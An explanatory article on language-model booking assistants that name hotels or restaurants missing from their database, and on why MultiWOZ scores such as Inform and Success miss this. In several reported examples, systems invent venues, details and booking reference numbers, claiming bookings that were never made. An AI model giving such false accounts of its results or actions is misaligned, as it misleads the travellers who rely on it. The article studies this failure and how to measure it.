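# Fabricated Entities in Task-Oriented Dialogue with Language Models

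## What a fabricated entity is, and when it counts as hallucination

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a user complete a defined task through conversation, such as finding a restaurant or booking a hotel room. An open-domain chatbot, by contrast, has no set task and aims mainly to keep the conversation engaging. The task-oriented system works from a database, a fixed set of records of what is available, and is useful only if its replies agree with those records.

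Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text, now write the replies in many of these systems. Sometimes they recommend a hotel or restaurant that does not exist, which is a fabricated entity. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) uses a nonexistent restaurant to illustrate how one such error can make the whole task fail. Researchers usually call this error a "hallucination", but that word also covers other kinds of mistakes.

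### From request to reply

An entity is one item with its own record in the database, such as a hotel, restaurant or train. The record consists of slots, which are named attributes such as area or price, and the values that fill them, such as north or cheap. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes informable slots, which users specify to narrow a search (area, price range), from requestable slots, which they ask about once they are considering a particular entity (phone number). The ontology is the full list of slots and their permitted values.

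Suppose a user types that they need a cheap hotel in the south. The system first turns the sentence into a dialogue state, the set of slot values the user has asked for so far (area = south, price = cheap). It updates the state if the user later adds a requirement, such as parking, or changes the area. The system then uses the state to query the database and gets back every record that fits, which may be none. Next it chooses an action, such as recommending one of the results, asking a question to narrow them down, or reporting that nothing fits. Finally, it puts the action into words. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes most architectures in roughly these terms, with a separate module for each step.

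A pipeline system has separate modules, while in an end-to-end system one model reads the conversation along with the database records and writes the reply. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, present these as the two main lines of research in the field, and Labruna and colleagues (2026) describe the technology as shifting from the first to the second. In practice the line between them is blurry. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) describes the typical language-model agent as extracting the user's intent, querying a database and generating a reply from the result. The query is still a distinct step, but the model words the reply and so determines which name appears in it.

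The design of a system limits the mistakes it can make. Some pipelines write delexicalised replies, with a placeholder such as [hotel_name] that a later step fills from a record, so a hotel without a record is unlikely to appear. A model that writes the finished sentence can produce any name. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, warned that an end-to-end system might invent an entity, and noted that researchers had done little to explore this possibility.

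### MultiWOZ and SGD

Research on these systems often uses two public collections of conversations. One, MultiWOZ (Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz), appeared in 2018 and holds 10,438 written conversations in which one person plays a tourist in Cambridge and another plays a clerk at an information centre. The conversations cover seven domains: hotels, restaurants, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police. About two thirds involve more than one domain, such as when a tourist finds a hotel and then wants a taxi to it.

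Budzianowski and colleagues recruited 1,249 crowd workers. The worker playing the tourist received goals in plain English. The worker playing the clerk, or "wizard", entered each request in a web form, which queried the database and displayed the matching records. The wizard then used these records to write a reply. The form entries also served as labels for the dialogue state at every turn, though a fair number were wrong, and later versions of the dataset tried to correct them.

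The designers gave some tourists goals that no record could satisfy. The clerk had to tell them so before they fell back on an alternative, such as British food when no Australasian restaurant turned up. Goals could also include a booking, with an instruction to get the reference number. The dataset's human clerks therefore routinely had to report that nothing matched and provide real reference numbers, and a system that invents a venue or a number fails at that part of the job.

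SGD, the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, was built in nearly the opposite way. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) had two programs play user and system, query a set of simulated services and produce an outline of each conversation. Crowd workers then paraphrased the outlines into natural English, under instructions to repeat every slot value exactly. The training set has 16,142 conversations, and the full dataset covers 20 domains and 45 services. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) puts the total at over 20,000 conversations. The "schema" describes each service's slots and functions in ordinary language, and a model has to work from that description even when the service is missing from its training data. The 2026 paper connects this idea to the Model Context Protocol, a current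 standard for linking language models to outside tools.

Both datasets describe real places, at least in part. MultiWOZ covers Cambridge, and Rastogi and colleagues filled SGD's tables with entities from Freebase, a public database of facts, because the attributes of real entities are related (a restaurant's name often suggests its cuisine). They generated artificially only what Freebase lacked, such as event dates and ticket counts. Each database therefore contains a small sample of the entities that exist, and the web text used to train language models mentions many restaurants outside that sample.

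### Hallucination, intrinsic and extrinsic

The term "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision, where, as Ji and colleagues recount, it once had the favourable sense of filling in plausible detail that an image lacked. In text it is a fault, which they define as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Judging whether content is unfaithful therefore depends on what counts as the source. For a summary, this is the document, while for a dialogue system it is the conversation so far and any outside knowledge the system has to draw on, which for a hotel-booking system means the database.

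They then divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example for task-oriented dialogue, the reply-writing module receives a structured message with name = Pickwick Hotel and price range = moderate. If the module writes that the Pickwick Hotel is in a high price range, the error is intrinsic. If it writes that the Pickwick Hotel in San Diego is moderately priced, the error is extrinsic because the message contains no city, though the hotel may well be in San Diego.

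An extrinsic hallucination can be true. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. They add that a correct extra fact may even help the reader of a summary, and that invention is more tolerable in dialogue than in summarization because a conversation has to engage as well as inform. That tolerance makes sense for small talk but very little sense for bookings. If a hotel has no record in the database, the system cannot look up its price or reserve a room, even if the hotel exists. Labruna and colleagues hold that replies in this setting must adhere to the database.

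*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) drew this division for summaries before the survey did, in slightly different words. An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic error adds material that is not there. For structured records, *Neural Path Hunter* (2021) turned the division into something close to a procedure, which checks each entity in the reply against the facts supplied to the system. If an entity is missing from those facts, the hallucination is extrinsic. If the entities are all there but the reply connects them in a way that the facts do not support, it is intrinsic.

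### Three hotels and five bad replies

A toy database shows how the labels work, and where they strain.

| Hotel | Area | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Alder House | north | cheap |
| Bell Hotel | centre | expensive |
| Carr Lodge | north | moderate |

The user wants a cheap hotel in the south. The dialogue state is area = south, price = cheap, and the query returns nothing. A good reply states that no hotel matches and offers to relax one of the conditions. The obvious suggestion is Alder House, which is cheap but in the north.

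A system replies, "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the south," but its database holds three hotel records, none of them for Elm Court. Elm Court is an unsupported entity, meaning one that a reply names and the system's database lacks. The hallucination is extrinsic by the definition of Ji and colleagues, because the reply makes a claim about the world that records of other hotels neither confirm nor refute. The reply would contradict the database under a closed-world assumption, which database designers often adopt and which treats anything without a record as false. That assumption suits claims about what the database lists, such as "We have a cheap hotel in the south," which the empty query result refutes.

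If a booking system says "There are two cheap hotels in the south" when its database lists none, the error is intrinsic because the statement contradicts the system's own records. A checker that only looks for unknown names would miss this error, since the sentence contains no name. Labruna and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a domain inconsistency. Their example is a system that announces three Spanish restaurants when its database lists two.

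**"Alder House is a cheap hotel in the south."** The entity is real and its price is right, but its area is wrong. This is the clearest intrinsic hallucination of the five, the same kind of mistake as giving too high a price for the Pickwick. Looking up the name would again miss the error. Finding it requires comparing each value in the reply with the record.

A system might say **"I have booked your room. The reference is QX7R2"** when it has made no booking. The hotel table has no column for bookings, so the reference is extrinsic to that table. A working system would also keep a log of its bookings, and the claim would contradict that log. The label therefore depends on which records count as the source. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues have a better term, "false commitment", which means that the agent claims a booking, a confirmation or a specific database result when the database returned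 none. (Read literally, this also covers Elm Court, if the system presents it as a search result.) The reference number is an invented slot value rather than an entity in its own right, though it may do more harm to a traveller who turns up with it than any wrong name would.

**"I have found a match: Bell Hotel."** Bell Hotel is in the database, and the reply gives no false price or area. The mistake is that the hotel doesn't match the request, which shows only when one compares the record with the request. Ji and colleagues count the dialogue history as part of the source, so the mistake is intrinsic by their definition. Qin and colleagues have separate labels for a reply that contradicts the user's current query, the earlier conversation, or the knowledge base, which is their name for the database. In their example, a driver asks for directions to a petrol station called Valero, and the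 system gives a route to Willows Market despite what it says is heavy traffic there. This reply gets several labels, because the driver never asked for Willows Market and the records show no traffic near it. Labruna and colleagues would call Bell Hotel a dialogic inconsistency, like the Lebanese restaurant that a system in their own example offers to someone who asked for Spanish food. Bell Hotel would be acceptable in a reply that admitted there was no match and then mentioned it as an expensive alternative in the centre.

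Of the five replies, only the one naming Elm Court gives the user a venue that has no record. A hallucination rate that pools all five therefore doesn't directly measure how often a model invents places.

### Unsupported is wider than fabricated

Elm Court could still be a real place in the south of the town whose owner never registered it with the booking service. It would then be unsupported but not fabricated, because a fabricated entity is an unsupported one that does not exist anywhere.

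Suppose a system built on the MultiWOZ database recommends a real Cambridge restaurant that is missing from the database. The user could eat there, but the system has still made an error, because it has no basis for anything it adds about the price or opening hours and cannot book a table. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) state that a claim can be factually correct and yet lack support in the context the model was supposed to use. For RAGTruth, one of the test sets in their study, human annotators marked every passage in a model's answer that the supplied text contradicted or failed to support, so a true statement could count as hallucinated.

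A database check cannot distinguish a real restaurant that is missing from its records from an invented one, because both come back as "not found". Better matching will not help, since the database holds no information about anything outside it. Telling them apart requires a second source, such as a map, a business directory or a web search, but that source may also lack a restaurant that opened last month or closed last year. Finding the restaurant there proves that it exists or existed, while failing to find it only makes fabrication likely. Spelling differences can also cause false alarms in the database check. MultiWOZ's ontology at one stage listed "a and b guesthouse" and "a and b guest house" as different values, and a strict comparison would treat one of them as unknown whenever the record has the other.

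A recommendation can be false even if the entity it names exists. In an example from the survey by Ji and colleagues, a system that recommends hotels in Hong Kong says that Raffles Hotel is in the Central area, although no such hotel is in its knowledge base. A footnote points out that Raffles is a real hotel in Singapore. For a traveller in Hong Kong, the recommendation is no more useful than if the model had made up the name.

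*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2022 survey, redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data and intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the input. The intrinsic category now includes content that the input merely fails to support. In the paper's example of extrinsic hallucination, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong, and the model describes the shop's collection of novels. Agnimo and colleagues use the same definitions. Under them, a hotel missing from the search results in the prompt is an intrinsic hallucination, whereas the survey called it extrinsic. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" are therefore comparable between papers only if the papers use the same definition.

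One advantage of the newer scheme is that its two labels together come close to separating unsupported entities from fabricated ones. A real restaurant described in the training text would be intrinsic only, while a wholly invented one would lack support in both the training text and the database. The labels are hard to apply, though, because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by using Wikipedia as a stand-in and by asking about things they know don't exist, but an engineer can't use either method to check whether a particular restaurant in a reply is real. Whoever runs the system can search the database, which is a good practical reason to keep the 2022 definitions for this problem. An experiment that compares names with a database counts unsupported entities, and if the matching is sound, that count is an upper limit on the number of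 fabricated ones.

### What the user can see

Customers of a booking assistant most need to notice the error, but they have the least information to go on. They are in the position of the tourist in the MultiWOZ set-up, who saw a list of goals and the clerk's replies, while only the clerk saw the records. To these customers, "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the south" looks exactly like a correct answer, and so does the same sentence about Alder House. They might question Bell Hotel if the reply mentioned its price. They will probably find out at the reception desk that the reference number was invented.

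People are good at spotting contradictions when they have the records. Qin and colleagues built a test set by planting contradictions in the replies of an in-car assistant, then asked three experts whether each reply conflicted with the user's query, the earlier conversation or the accompanying knowledge base. The experts got all three labels right for 93.2% of the samples, compared with 51.3% for the best model in 2021. The planted contradictions may have been easier to spot than the ones models produce unprompted, but the human score suggests that hotel customers are limited more by lack of access to the database than by lack of ability to check replies against it.

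Even people who can check an assistant's answers often don't. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people using AI assistants to learn software, ChatGPT directed a participant to a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist in the application, and the participant kept trusting it. Fourteen of the 16 participants assumed that a second assistant, SoftAIBot, was correct because its answers were well formatted. These participants could compare the instructions with the software, whereas a hotel customer can at most search the web for the hotel's name. That search may expose an invented hotel. But if the hotel is real and merely missing from the database, the search will find it, and the customer will have more reason to expect a room that the system cannot book.

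## How standard benchmark scores can miss an invented venue

Researchers who test a system on MultiWOZ have a copy of the database, which the hotel customer lacks, so they could catch an invented hotel like Elm Court by looking it up. The usual scoring method doesn't allow this check because it uses replies that contain no names and infers from other information which hotel the system must have offered.

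Delexicalisation replaces names and values with placeholders, so "Alder House is a cheap hotel in the north" becomes "[hotel_name] is a [hotel_price] hotel in the [hotel_area]". One reason for doing this is that several hotels may suit a request equally well, and a system shouldn't lose marks for choosing a different one from the human clerk. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, add that placeholders make the model's task simpler and its scores comparable with earlier work. Chung, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *InstructTODS*, delexicalise replies to avoid favouring models that give more information.

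A working pipeline later fills the placeholder with a name from a record, but scoring has no such step. If a model invents a hotel called "Elm Court" and a researcher replaces the name with [hotel_name] before scoring, the scored text no longer shows the error.

### Inform and Success, step by step

The Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system offered a suitable entity in every domain the user asked about. The Success rate is the share in which it also gave every detail the user requested, such as a phone number. However, the code that computes Inform does not check the name in the reply.

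One example is *metric.py*, a scoring script that the developers of one MultiWOZ system published on GitHub. It has a setting called same_eval_as_cambridge, on by default, which suggests that they meant to reproduce the evaluation of the Cambridge group behind the dataset. For a hotel request, the script works like this:

1. It searches each of the system's replies for the name placeholder, which it writes as [value_name].
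2. When it finds one, it takes the dialogue state that the system produced at that turn and queries the database with it.
3. It records every hotel that the query returns as a hotel the system offered.
4. After the last turn, it queries the database again, this time with the user's actual goal, and counts a match if the two lists share at least one hotel.
5. If every domain in the conversation has a match, the conversation counts towards Inform. The script then looks for a placeholder for each detail the user wanted, and if it finds them all, the conversation counts towards Success.

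Suppose the toy database of three hotels also lists phone numbers, and a user wants a cheap hotel in the north and its number. Only Alder House matches. The system gets the dialogue state right (area = north, price = cheap) but replies, "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the north. Its phone number is 01632 960123." It has made up both the hotel and the number. After delexicalisation, the reply reads "[value_name] is a [value_price] hotel in the [value_area]. Its phone number is [value_phone]."

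The script finds [value_name], queries the database for cheap hotels in the north, and gets Alder House. It records Alder House as the system's offer, although the system never mentioned it. The query built from the user's goal also returns Alder House, so the conversation counts towards Inform. The reply also contains the phone placeholder, so the conversation counts towards Success. The correct reply would have been reduced to the same placeholders and scored the same.

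When a reply names a hotel, then, Inform mostly measures whether the system had understood the request by that point. That is useful to know, but joint goal accuracy (the share of turns in which the whole dialogue state is correct) already measures nearly the same thing.

The script also misses invented names when the database has no match, which is when a system is most likely to invent one. Suppose the user first asks for a cheap hotel in the south. The system offers Elm Court, the script's query returns nothing, and the script records no venue. In the next turn the user settles for the north, the area specified in the stored goal, and the system says "[value_name] is available". The script now records Alder House and counts a match. A system that had correctly reported no cheap hotels in the south would have got the same score. The invention lowers the score only if the system never names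 a hotel while its dialogue state fits a suitable record.

These scores can also miss an invented venue because researchers usually compute them on recorded conversations. The model writes a reply at each turn, but the next user message is the one a crowd worker typed to a human clerk in 2018, so no user tries to book Elm Court and finds that it doesn't exist.

Several other rules in *metric.py* make a match easier. The match is automatic if the user's goal already names a hotel, and for taxis, police and hospitals, where the system has no venue to recommend. A vague dialogue state can also help, because the script keeps the full list of query results. A system that had recorded only "north" would get credit for both Alder House and Carr Lodge, one of which is right. An earlier approach, still visible in disabled lines of the code, picked one result at random, so the vague state would have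 failed about half the time.

The script counts a [value_reference] placeholder only if the database status for that turn includes "booked" or "ok", so a booking reference given without a successful booking should not count. The only other details it scores are phone numbers, addresses, postcodes and train IDs, and for those the placeholder alone is enough.

Scores also depend on how names are turned into placeholders. A model may write the placeholders itself, leaving no name to check. Or a program may search the finished reply for known values and replace them, as *metric.py* does for a smaller restaurant dataset. Such a program would find "Alder House" in its list but not "Elm Court", so the invented name would stay in the text, the script would find no placeholder, and the system would get no credit for an offer. This lowers Inform, but the score would be the same if the system had asked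 a question instead of recommending a hotel. Two other settings in *metric.py* let researchers substitute the annotated domain and dialogue state for the system's own, so identical replies can receive different scores in different papers.

### Entity F1 and slot error rate

Papers often report BLEU alongside Inform and Success. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human reference reply, and on delexicalised text it can't distinguish one hotel from another either.

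Two other measures can register a wrong name, depending on how researchers apply them. Entity F1 compares the entities in a reply, which include names and values such as "cheap", with those in the reference reply. Precision is the share of the reply's entities that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's entities that occur in the reply, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Slot error rate compares the reply with the action the system had chosen, such as recommending a given hotel and stating its price and area. It is the number of missing and redundant slots divided by the number required.

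This example scores only the first sentence of the invented reply, "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the north," against the reference "Alder House is a cheap hotel in the north." The required slots are name, price and area. The reply and the reference each have three values and share two of them, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67. For slot error rate, Alder House is missing and Elm Court is redundant, which makes two errors over three required slots, or 67%.

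Both results depend on the scoring program recognising "Elm Court" as a hotel name. If it finds names by checking the reply against a list from the database, it will skip Elm Court. The program then recognises only two values in the reply, both correct, so precision rises to 1, recall stays at 2/3, and F1 rises to 0.80.

| Hotel named in the reply | Counts towards Inform | Entity F1, all names recognised | Entity F1, only database names recognised | Slot error rate on values | Slot error rate on placeholders |
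|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder House (correct) | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Carr Lodge (real, but moderately priced) | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 67% | 0% |
| Elm Court (invented) | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 | 67% | 0% |

When entities are recognised using a database list, the invented hotel gets a higher F1 than a real hotel that doesn't fit. Even with perfect recognition, F1 can't distinguish the two. It also penalises harmless differences. If the database held a second cheap hotel in the north and the system recommended it, F1 would again be 0.67. Entity F1 detects departures from one clerk's answer, not just invented names.

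Slot error rate measures departures from the system's own plan. If it is computed on values, it detects that a model wrote "Elm Court" instead of the planned "Alder House", but if it is computed on placeholders, it detects only slots that the reply left out or added. Neither version detects an invented name that was already in the plan, because a reply that repeats the name has no missing or redundant slots. A low slot error rate is therefore little evidence that the hotel has a record. Budzianowski and colleagues list slot error rate for their 2018 baseline (2.99%) in a different table from its Inform rate (71.29%) and Success rate (60.96%), and the two kinds of score measure different things.

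### Placeholders meet ChatGPT

These scores date from a time when researchers trained systems specifically on MultiWOZ, and many of those systems produced placeholders by design. Hudeček and Dušek applied the method to general-purpose language models in early 2023. They tested ChatGPT and four open-weight models: Alpaca-LoRA-7B, Tk-Instruct-11B, GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B and OPT-IML-30B. All five are now long out of date. At each turn, the model identified the domain, updated the dialogue state, and then wrote a reply from the database results. They instructed it to use placeholders instead of names.

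On MultiWOZ 2.2, ChatGPT's Success rate was 31% without examples in its prompt and 44% with a few. The four open-weight models reached only 3% or 4% without examples. When Hudeček and Dušek supplied both examples and the correct dialogue state, ChatGPT rose to 68% and the open-weight models to between 28% and 46%. Part of the gain surely came from better database results in the prompt. But if their scorer identifies the offered venue the way *metric.py* does, the correct state would also have raised the score directly, whatever the model wrote around the placeholder.

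They then read about 20 dialogues per model, all of which had failed the automatic Success test. They found hallucination, meaning content without a basis in the context, "such as offering entities that are not included in the database", in roughly 10 to 20% of them, or two to four dialogues per model. They considered it perhaps the most important error and thought better prompts would probably not fix it.

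This percentage includes other ungrounded content and comes only from failed dialogues, so it is not a general rate of invented venues. The sample could not have included a dialogue like the Elm Court example, which passes the Success test. Even in the failed dialogues, placeholders make invented hotels hard to detect. An invented hotel is visible only if the model wrote out its name despite the instruction, or offered a placeholder when the search had found nothing. Hudeček and Dušek report that the models sometimes failed to delexicalise values. A scorer that checks only for placeholders would give no credit for a correct name written in full, so it can score a dialogue too low as well as too high.

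The models had higher success rates in human evaluation than in automatic scoring. Six annotators held 25 conversations with each of the two best models, and judged 76% of ChatGPT's and 64% of Tk-Instruct's successful. The annotators could correct misunderstandings during the conversations, which explains some of the gap. They answered questions about whether the system had handled each part of the task, how often it needed correcting, and whether it had captured their information correctly, but not about whether the recommended venue was in the database.

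### A better Inform rate and twice the hallucination

The clearest case of misleading scores comes from Chung and colleagues, who in 2023 compared two ways of connecting a language model to the MultiWOZ 2.1 database. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but don't specify which produced their end-to-end results.

The naive design puts the whole database into the prompt, except for unneeded columns and very long values, followed by the conversation. The model has to find a suitable record and write the reply in one step, and is instructed to recommend a single option.

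The proposed design, InstructTODS, splits the job into steps. The model first describes in plain language what the user is looking for. It turns that description into a specific request for information, using the database's column names, and writes code to run the query. It then extracts the relevant facts from the result and decides whether they answer the request. If they don't, it tries another query, until it has an answer or concludes that the database has none. It writes the reply only after this, using the extracted facts and the conversation. If it has found nothing, it asks the user for more information.

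| | Naive design | InstructTODS |
|---|---|---|
| Inform rate | 94.9% | 90.7% |
| Success rate | 82.16% | 76.2% |
| BLEU | 3.95 | 3.94 |
| Hallucinated share of entities (expert check) | about 22% | 11% |

The naive design does better on the automatic scores. Its Inform rate is higher than those of all five systems in the comparison that were trained for the task, the best of which reached 91.9%. But an expert in task-oriented dialogue also read the replies and classified the entities in them as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. In InstructTODS's replies, 11% of entities were hallucinated, which Chung and colleagues describe as half the amount for the naive design, so the naive figure must be about 22%. InstructTODS also did better on correctness, by 15%.

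Only one expert checked the systems' replies, and the sample was 50 replies from each. If each reply contributed a single judgment, a gap between 11% and 22% could easily be due to chance. Most replies probably contained several entities, which makes the evidence stronger, but errors within a reply tend to occur together. The exact two-to-one ratio therefore deserves little weight. The direction of the difference is more believable, because the naive design has to pick its facts out of an entire database while writing.

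Chung and colleagues count details such as times and addresses as entities, so their 22% figure is not the share of replies that recommend an invented hotel. They found that times and addresses were especially prone to hallucination, and the automatic scores miss errors in both. *metric.py* gives credit for any [value_address], right or wrong, and doesn't score times at all. After delexicalisation, a sample InstructTODS reply reads "Great, I found [value_name] located at [value_address] [value_postcode]," which would be the same whether the hotel and its address were correct or invented.

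In another of their samples, from a separate test of GPT-4, the model invents a single detail. The user asks what type of architecture All Saints Church in Cambridge has. The database lists only its type of attraction, "architecture", and the prompt tells the model to say so and add nothing. GPT-4 replies that the church "features Gothic architecture". That may well be true of the real church, but the model had no support for it. Chung and colleagues mark the reply as hallucinated, though it would not affect the Inform or Success scores.

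Chung and colleagues don't explain why the naive design scored higher on Inform, but the scoring rules suggest a reason. A model with hundreds of names in its prompt can always recommend one, and every recommendation becomes a placeholder. When its queries fail, InstructTODS asks for more information, which produces no placeholder. Its queries failed fairly often in conversations that covered several domains, because it combined columns from different tables, such as "food" from restaurants and "destination" from trains. So some of its lost points probably reflect real failures to find a venue, while others may come from asking a question instead of naming a venue without evidence, and the Inform rate doesn't separate the two.

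The breakdown by domain is less informative than it looks. All seven systems have an Inform rate of exactly 100% for taxis, as expected if the match is automatic. For attractions, the naive design leads by 81.8% to 72.7%, but every score in that column is a multiple of one eleventh. This suggests a sample of only 11 conversations and a lead of one conversation.

Human ratings could also miss invented details. Three annotators scored replies from 1 to 4 for informativeness, helpfulness and how human they sounded. They rated the naive design the most informative, ahead of the human clerks. The informativeness scale measured how much information a reply gave, not whether it was correct, so an invented address could raise the rating. InstructTODS scored higher than both the naive design and the clerks on the other two scales.

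### Scoring replies with the names left in

The obvious way to catch an invented venue is to keep the full reply and compare it with the records. Researchers testing Llama 3 as a restaurant assistant did this with two measures, KB-Alignment and KB-Grounding. Labruna and colleagues restore names to delexicalised dialogues and check the result with a constraint solver. More often, recent proposals use a second language model to make the comparison.

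*TD-EVAL* has such a judge score every reply on whether it agrees with the information from the database, how well it fits the conversation, and whether it follows the system's policies. A second step compares whole dialogues from different systems. Scoring each reply separately can catch Elm Court even if the system later recommends Alder House.

*ToolTurns* (2026) likewise uses a judge to score consistency by comparing an assistant's claims with the output of its tools. It also scores whether the final answer is correct given that output. Each aspect gets one of five marks from 0 to 1. The overall score gives correctness a weight of 0.30, consistency, relevance and efficiency 0.20 each, and adaptability 0.10. If an invented hotel reduced both consistency and correctness to zero, an otherwise perfect dialogue would score 0.50. If the invention came early and only lowered the consistency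 mark by one step, the dialogue would still score 0.95. Anyone looking for invented venues would have to check the consistency marks separately.

A judge that can't see the database records is little better than a customer at spotting an invented venue. In *MAC* (2025), GPT-4o decides whether an agent's final response meets every requirement in the user's goal on MultiWOZ 2.4, including requested details such as the hotel's name. The goal states what the user wants but doesn't list the hotels that match. Unless the judge also receives the database results, it can accept "Elm Court" as the hotel's name as readily as "Alder House".

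Other researchers still measure task success but report wording errors separately. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) adds a concept error rate for individual replies, on the grounds that a system can complete a task and still occasionally hallucinate. This at least keeps readers from mistaking a good success rate for accuracy.

None of these proposals has become the standard, and the older scores remain in use. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) evaluates a system of cooperating language models with Inform, Success and BLEU against delexicalised references, and combines them as (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU. If a placeholder has replaced an invented name, the name does not directly affect any term of that formula. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes Inform and Success as the most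 common measures in earlier work and also uses them. Its system shows the user a table of all matching records in full, which leaves the model fewer names to write and makes Inform and Success equivalent.

Testing systems in live conversations is a partial improvement. In *clem:todd*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) have one language model play the user and another the booking system, while a control program runs the database queries and validates bookings. They tested GPT-4o and six open-weight models on 117 MultiWOZ tasks that end in a booking. They report Inform and booking accuracy but not Success, because their selected tasks don't ask for details such as phone numbers. An attempt to book Elm Court should fail validation, so an invented venue can affect the result, but it may not if the system only mentions the venue and then drops it.

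The same gap remains in *Lost with a Map* (2026), where a language model searches the MultiWOZ database, receives up to three matching records and writes a full reply. An existing program, MultiWozEvaluator, measures task success. An additional check compares the venues the model's query retrieved with those the correct query would have retrieved. A model could pass that check and still recommend a hotel that is in none of the records it received.

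Chalamalasetti and colleagues also tried to include InstructTODS in their live tests, which would have shown whether its lower hallucination rate led to better bookings. They had to leave it out because its code repeatedly failed to handle the language models' output.

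## Llama 3 as a restaurant assistant

*Are you a Good Assistant?* (Labruna, Brenna and colleagues, 2024) left the names in the replies and compared each reply with the restaurant records in the assistant's prompt. The assistant was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The results describe only this model, which was small even for 2024.

Human users first held 60 conversations with the model, half in English and half in Italian. Each user followed one of five scenarios for reserving a table, and the model's prompt listed ten restaurants from the MultiWOZ database. There were six such lists. The restaurants in three of them shared a cuisine, a price range or an area, and those in the other three differed as much as possible on one of these.

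For the main experiment, one copy of Llama 3 8B played the tourist and another played the assistant. The tourist copy received the instructions that MultiWOZ had given its human tourists. The assistant copy received 70 of the 110 restaurants in MultiWOZ's restaurant table, with a new random selection for each conversation. With no search step, it had to find a suitable record among the 70 while writing its reply, much as in the naive design that Chung and colleagues tested. The researchers published the resulting 1,311 conversations as The Dining Llamas of Oz.

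The assistant was instructed to rely strictly on the records and to be brief. Its replies still averaged about 125 tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly five times the length of the tourist's messages, which gave it ample opportunity to add details that no record supports. The English prompt also included an instruction to "give a random reservation number to the user" once the assistant had found a restaurant. The assistant had no booking system, so it had to make up the number, which would be an error in a real assistant.

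### Two tests for each reply

Each reply gets a pass or fail on two tests. ("KB" stands for knowledge base, the paper's name for the database.)

- **KB-Alignment:** the reply contradicts nothing in the database.
- **KB-Grounding:** the reply adds nothing that is absent from the database.

Failing the first test roughly corresponds to an intrinsic hallucination, as Ji and colleagues defined it in 2022, and failing the second to an extrinsic one. A turn is correct if it passes both tests, and a dialogue is correct if every turn is.

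The paper illustrates the tests with three records:

| Restaurant | Area | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafton Hotel Restaurant | east | British | expensive |
| The River Bar Steakhouse and Grill | centre | modern European | cheap |
| Two Two | north | French | expensive |

A user asks for British food. Llama 3 correctly offers the Grafton, then adds the River Bar, which it describes as serving a mix of British and modern European dishes. This reply fails KB-Alignment and passes KB-Grounding. The user then asks whether there is anything in the north. Llama 3 offers Two Two, which it describes as serving British cuisine, with a menu of "classic comfort food and seasonal specials". This reply fails both tests because it contradicts the record on the type of food and adds a menu that is not in the record.

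Neither failure rate measures how often the model invents restaurants. Two Two is in the database, so a reply can fail both tests without naming an unsupported entity. A reply that names an invented restaurant can pass KB-Alignment because there is no record to contradict. It should fail KB-Grounding, but so should a reply that gives a real restaurant an invented menu.

The line between the tests is also unclear. The paper counts the River Bar's British dishes only as a contradiction. But the instructions for judging KB-Grounding use almost the same mistake as an example of a failure, in which a reply says that a restaurant serves British and Indian food when the database lists only Indian. A judge who followed that example would fail the River Bar reply on both tests.

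Some bad recommendations could pass both. In the final version of the evaluation, the judge received the user's latest message, the reply and the records, but not the earlier conversation. If the user had made the request in an earlier message, the judge could miss that a recommended venue was real but didn't match it, as with the Bell Hotel.

### Results on 262 conversations

The main results cover the 262 conversations in the validation and test portions of the dataset. GPT-4o, a larger proprietary model from OpenAI, judged the replies. It first excluded those with nothing to check, such as goodbyes, leaving 656 replies.

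| | All | Successful bookings | Failed bookings | Short (up to three exchanges) | Long (four or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 262 | 196 | 66 | 187 | 75 |
| Replies checked | 656 | 494 | 162 | 411 | 245 |
| KB-Alignment | 41.46% | 42.51% | 38.27% | 42.09% | 40.41% |
| KB-Grounding | 38.26% | 41.50% | 28.40% | 38.44% | 37.96% |
| Correct turns | 26.35% | 28.59% | 19.62% | 29.02% | 22.80% |
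| Correct dialogues | 8.78% | 11.29% | 0.5% | 11.23% | 3.17% |

Only about a quarter of the replies passed both tests. By subtraction, about 47% failed both, 12% contradicted a record without adding anything, and 15% added something without contradicting a record. The 15% would include any reply whose only fault was naming an unlisted restaurant, but it also includes replies that only embellished a menu. Some replies that failed both tests may also have named unlisted restaurants.

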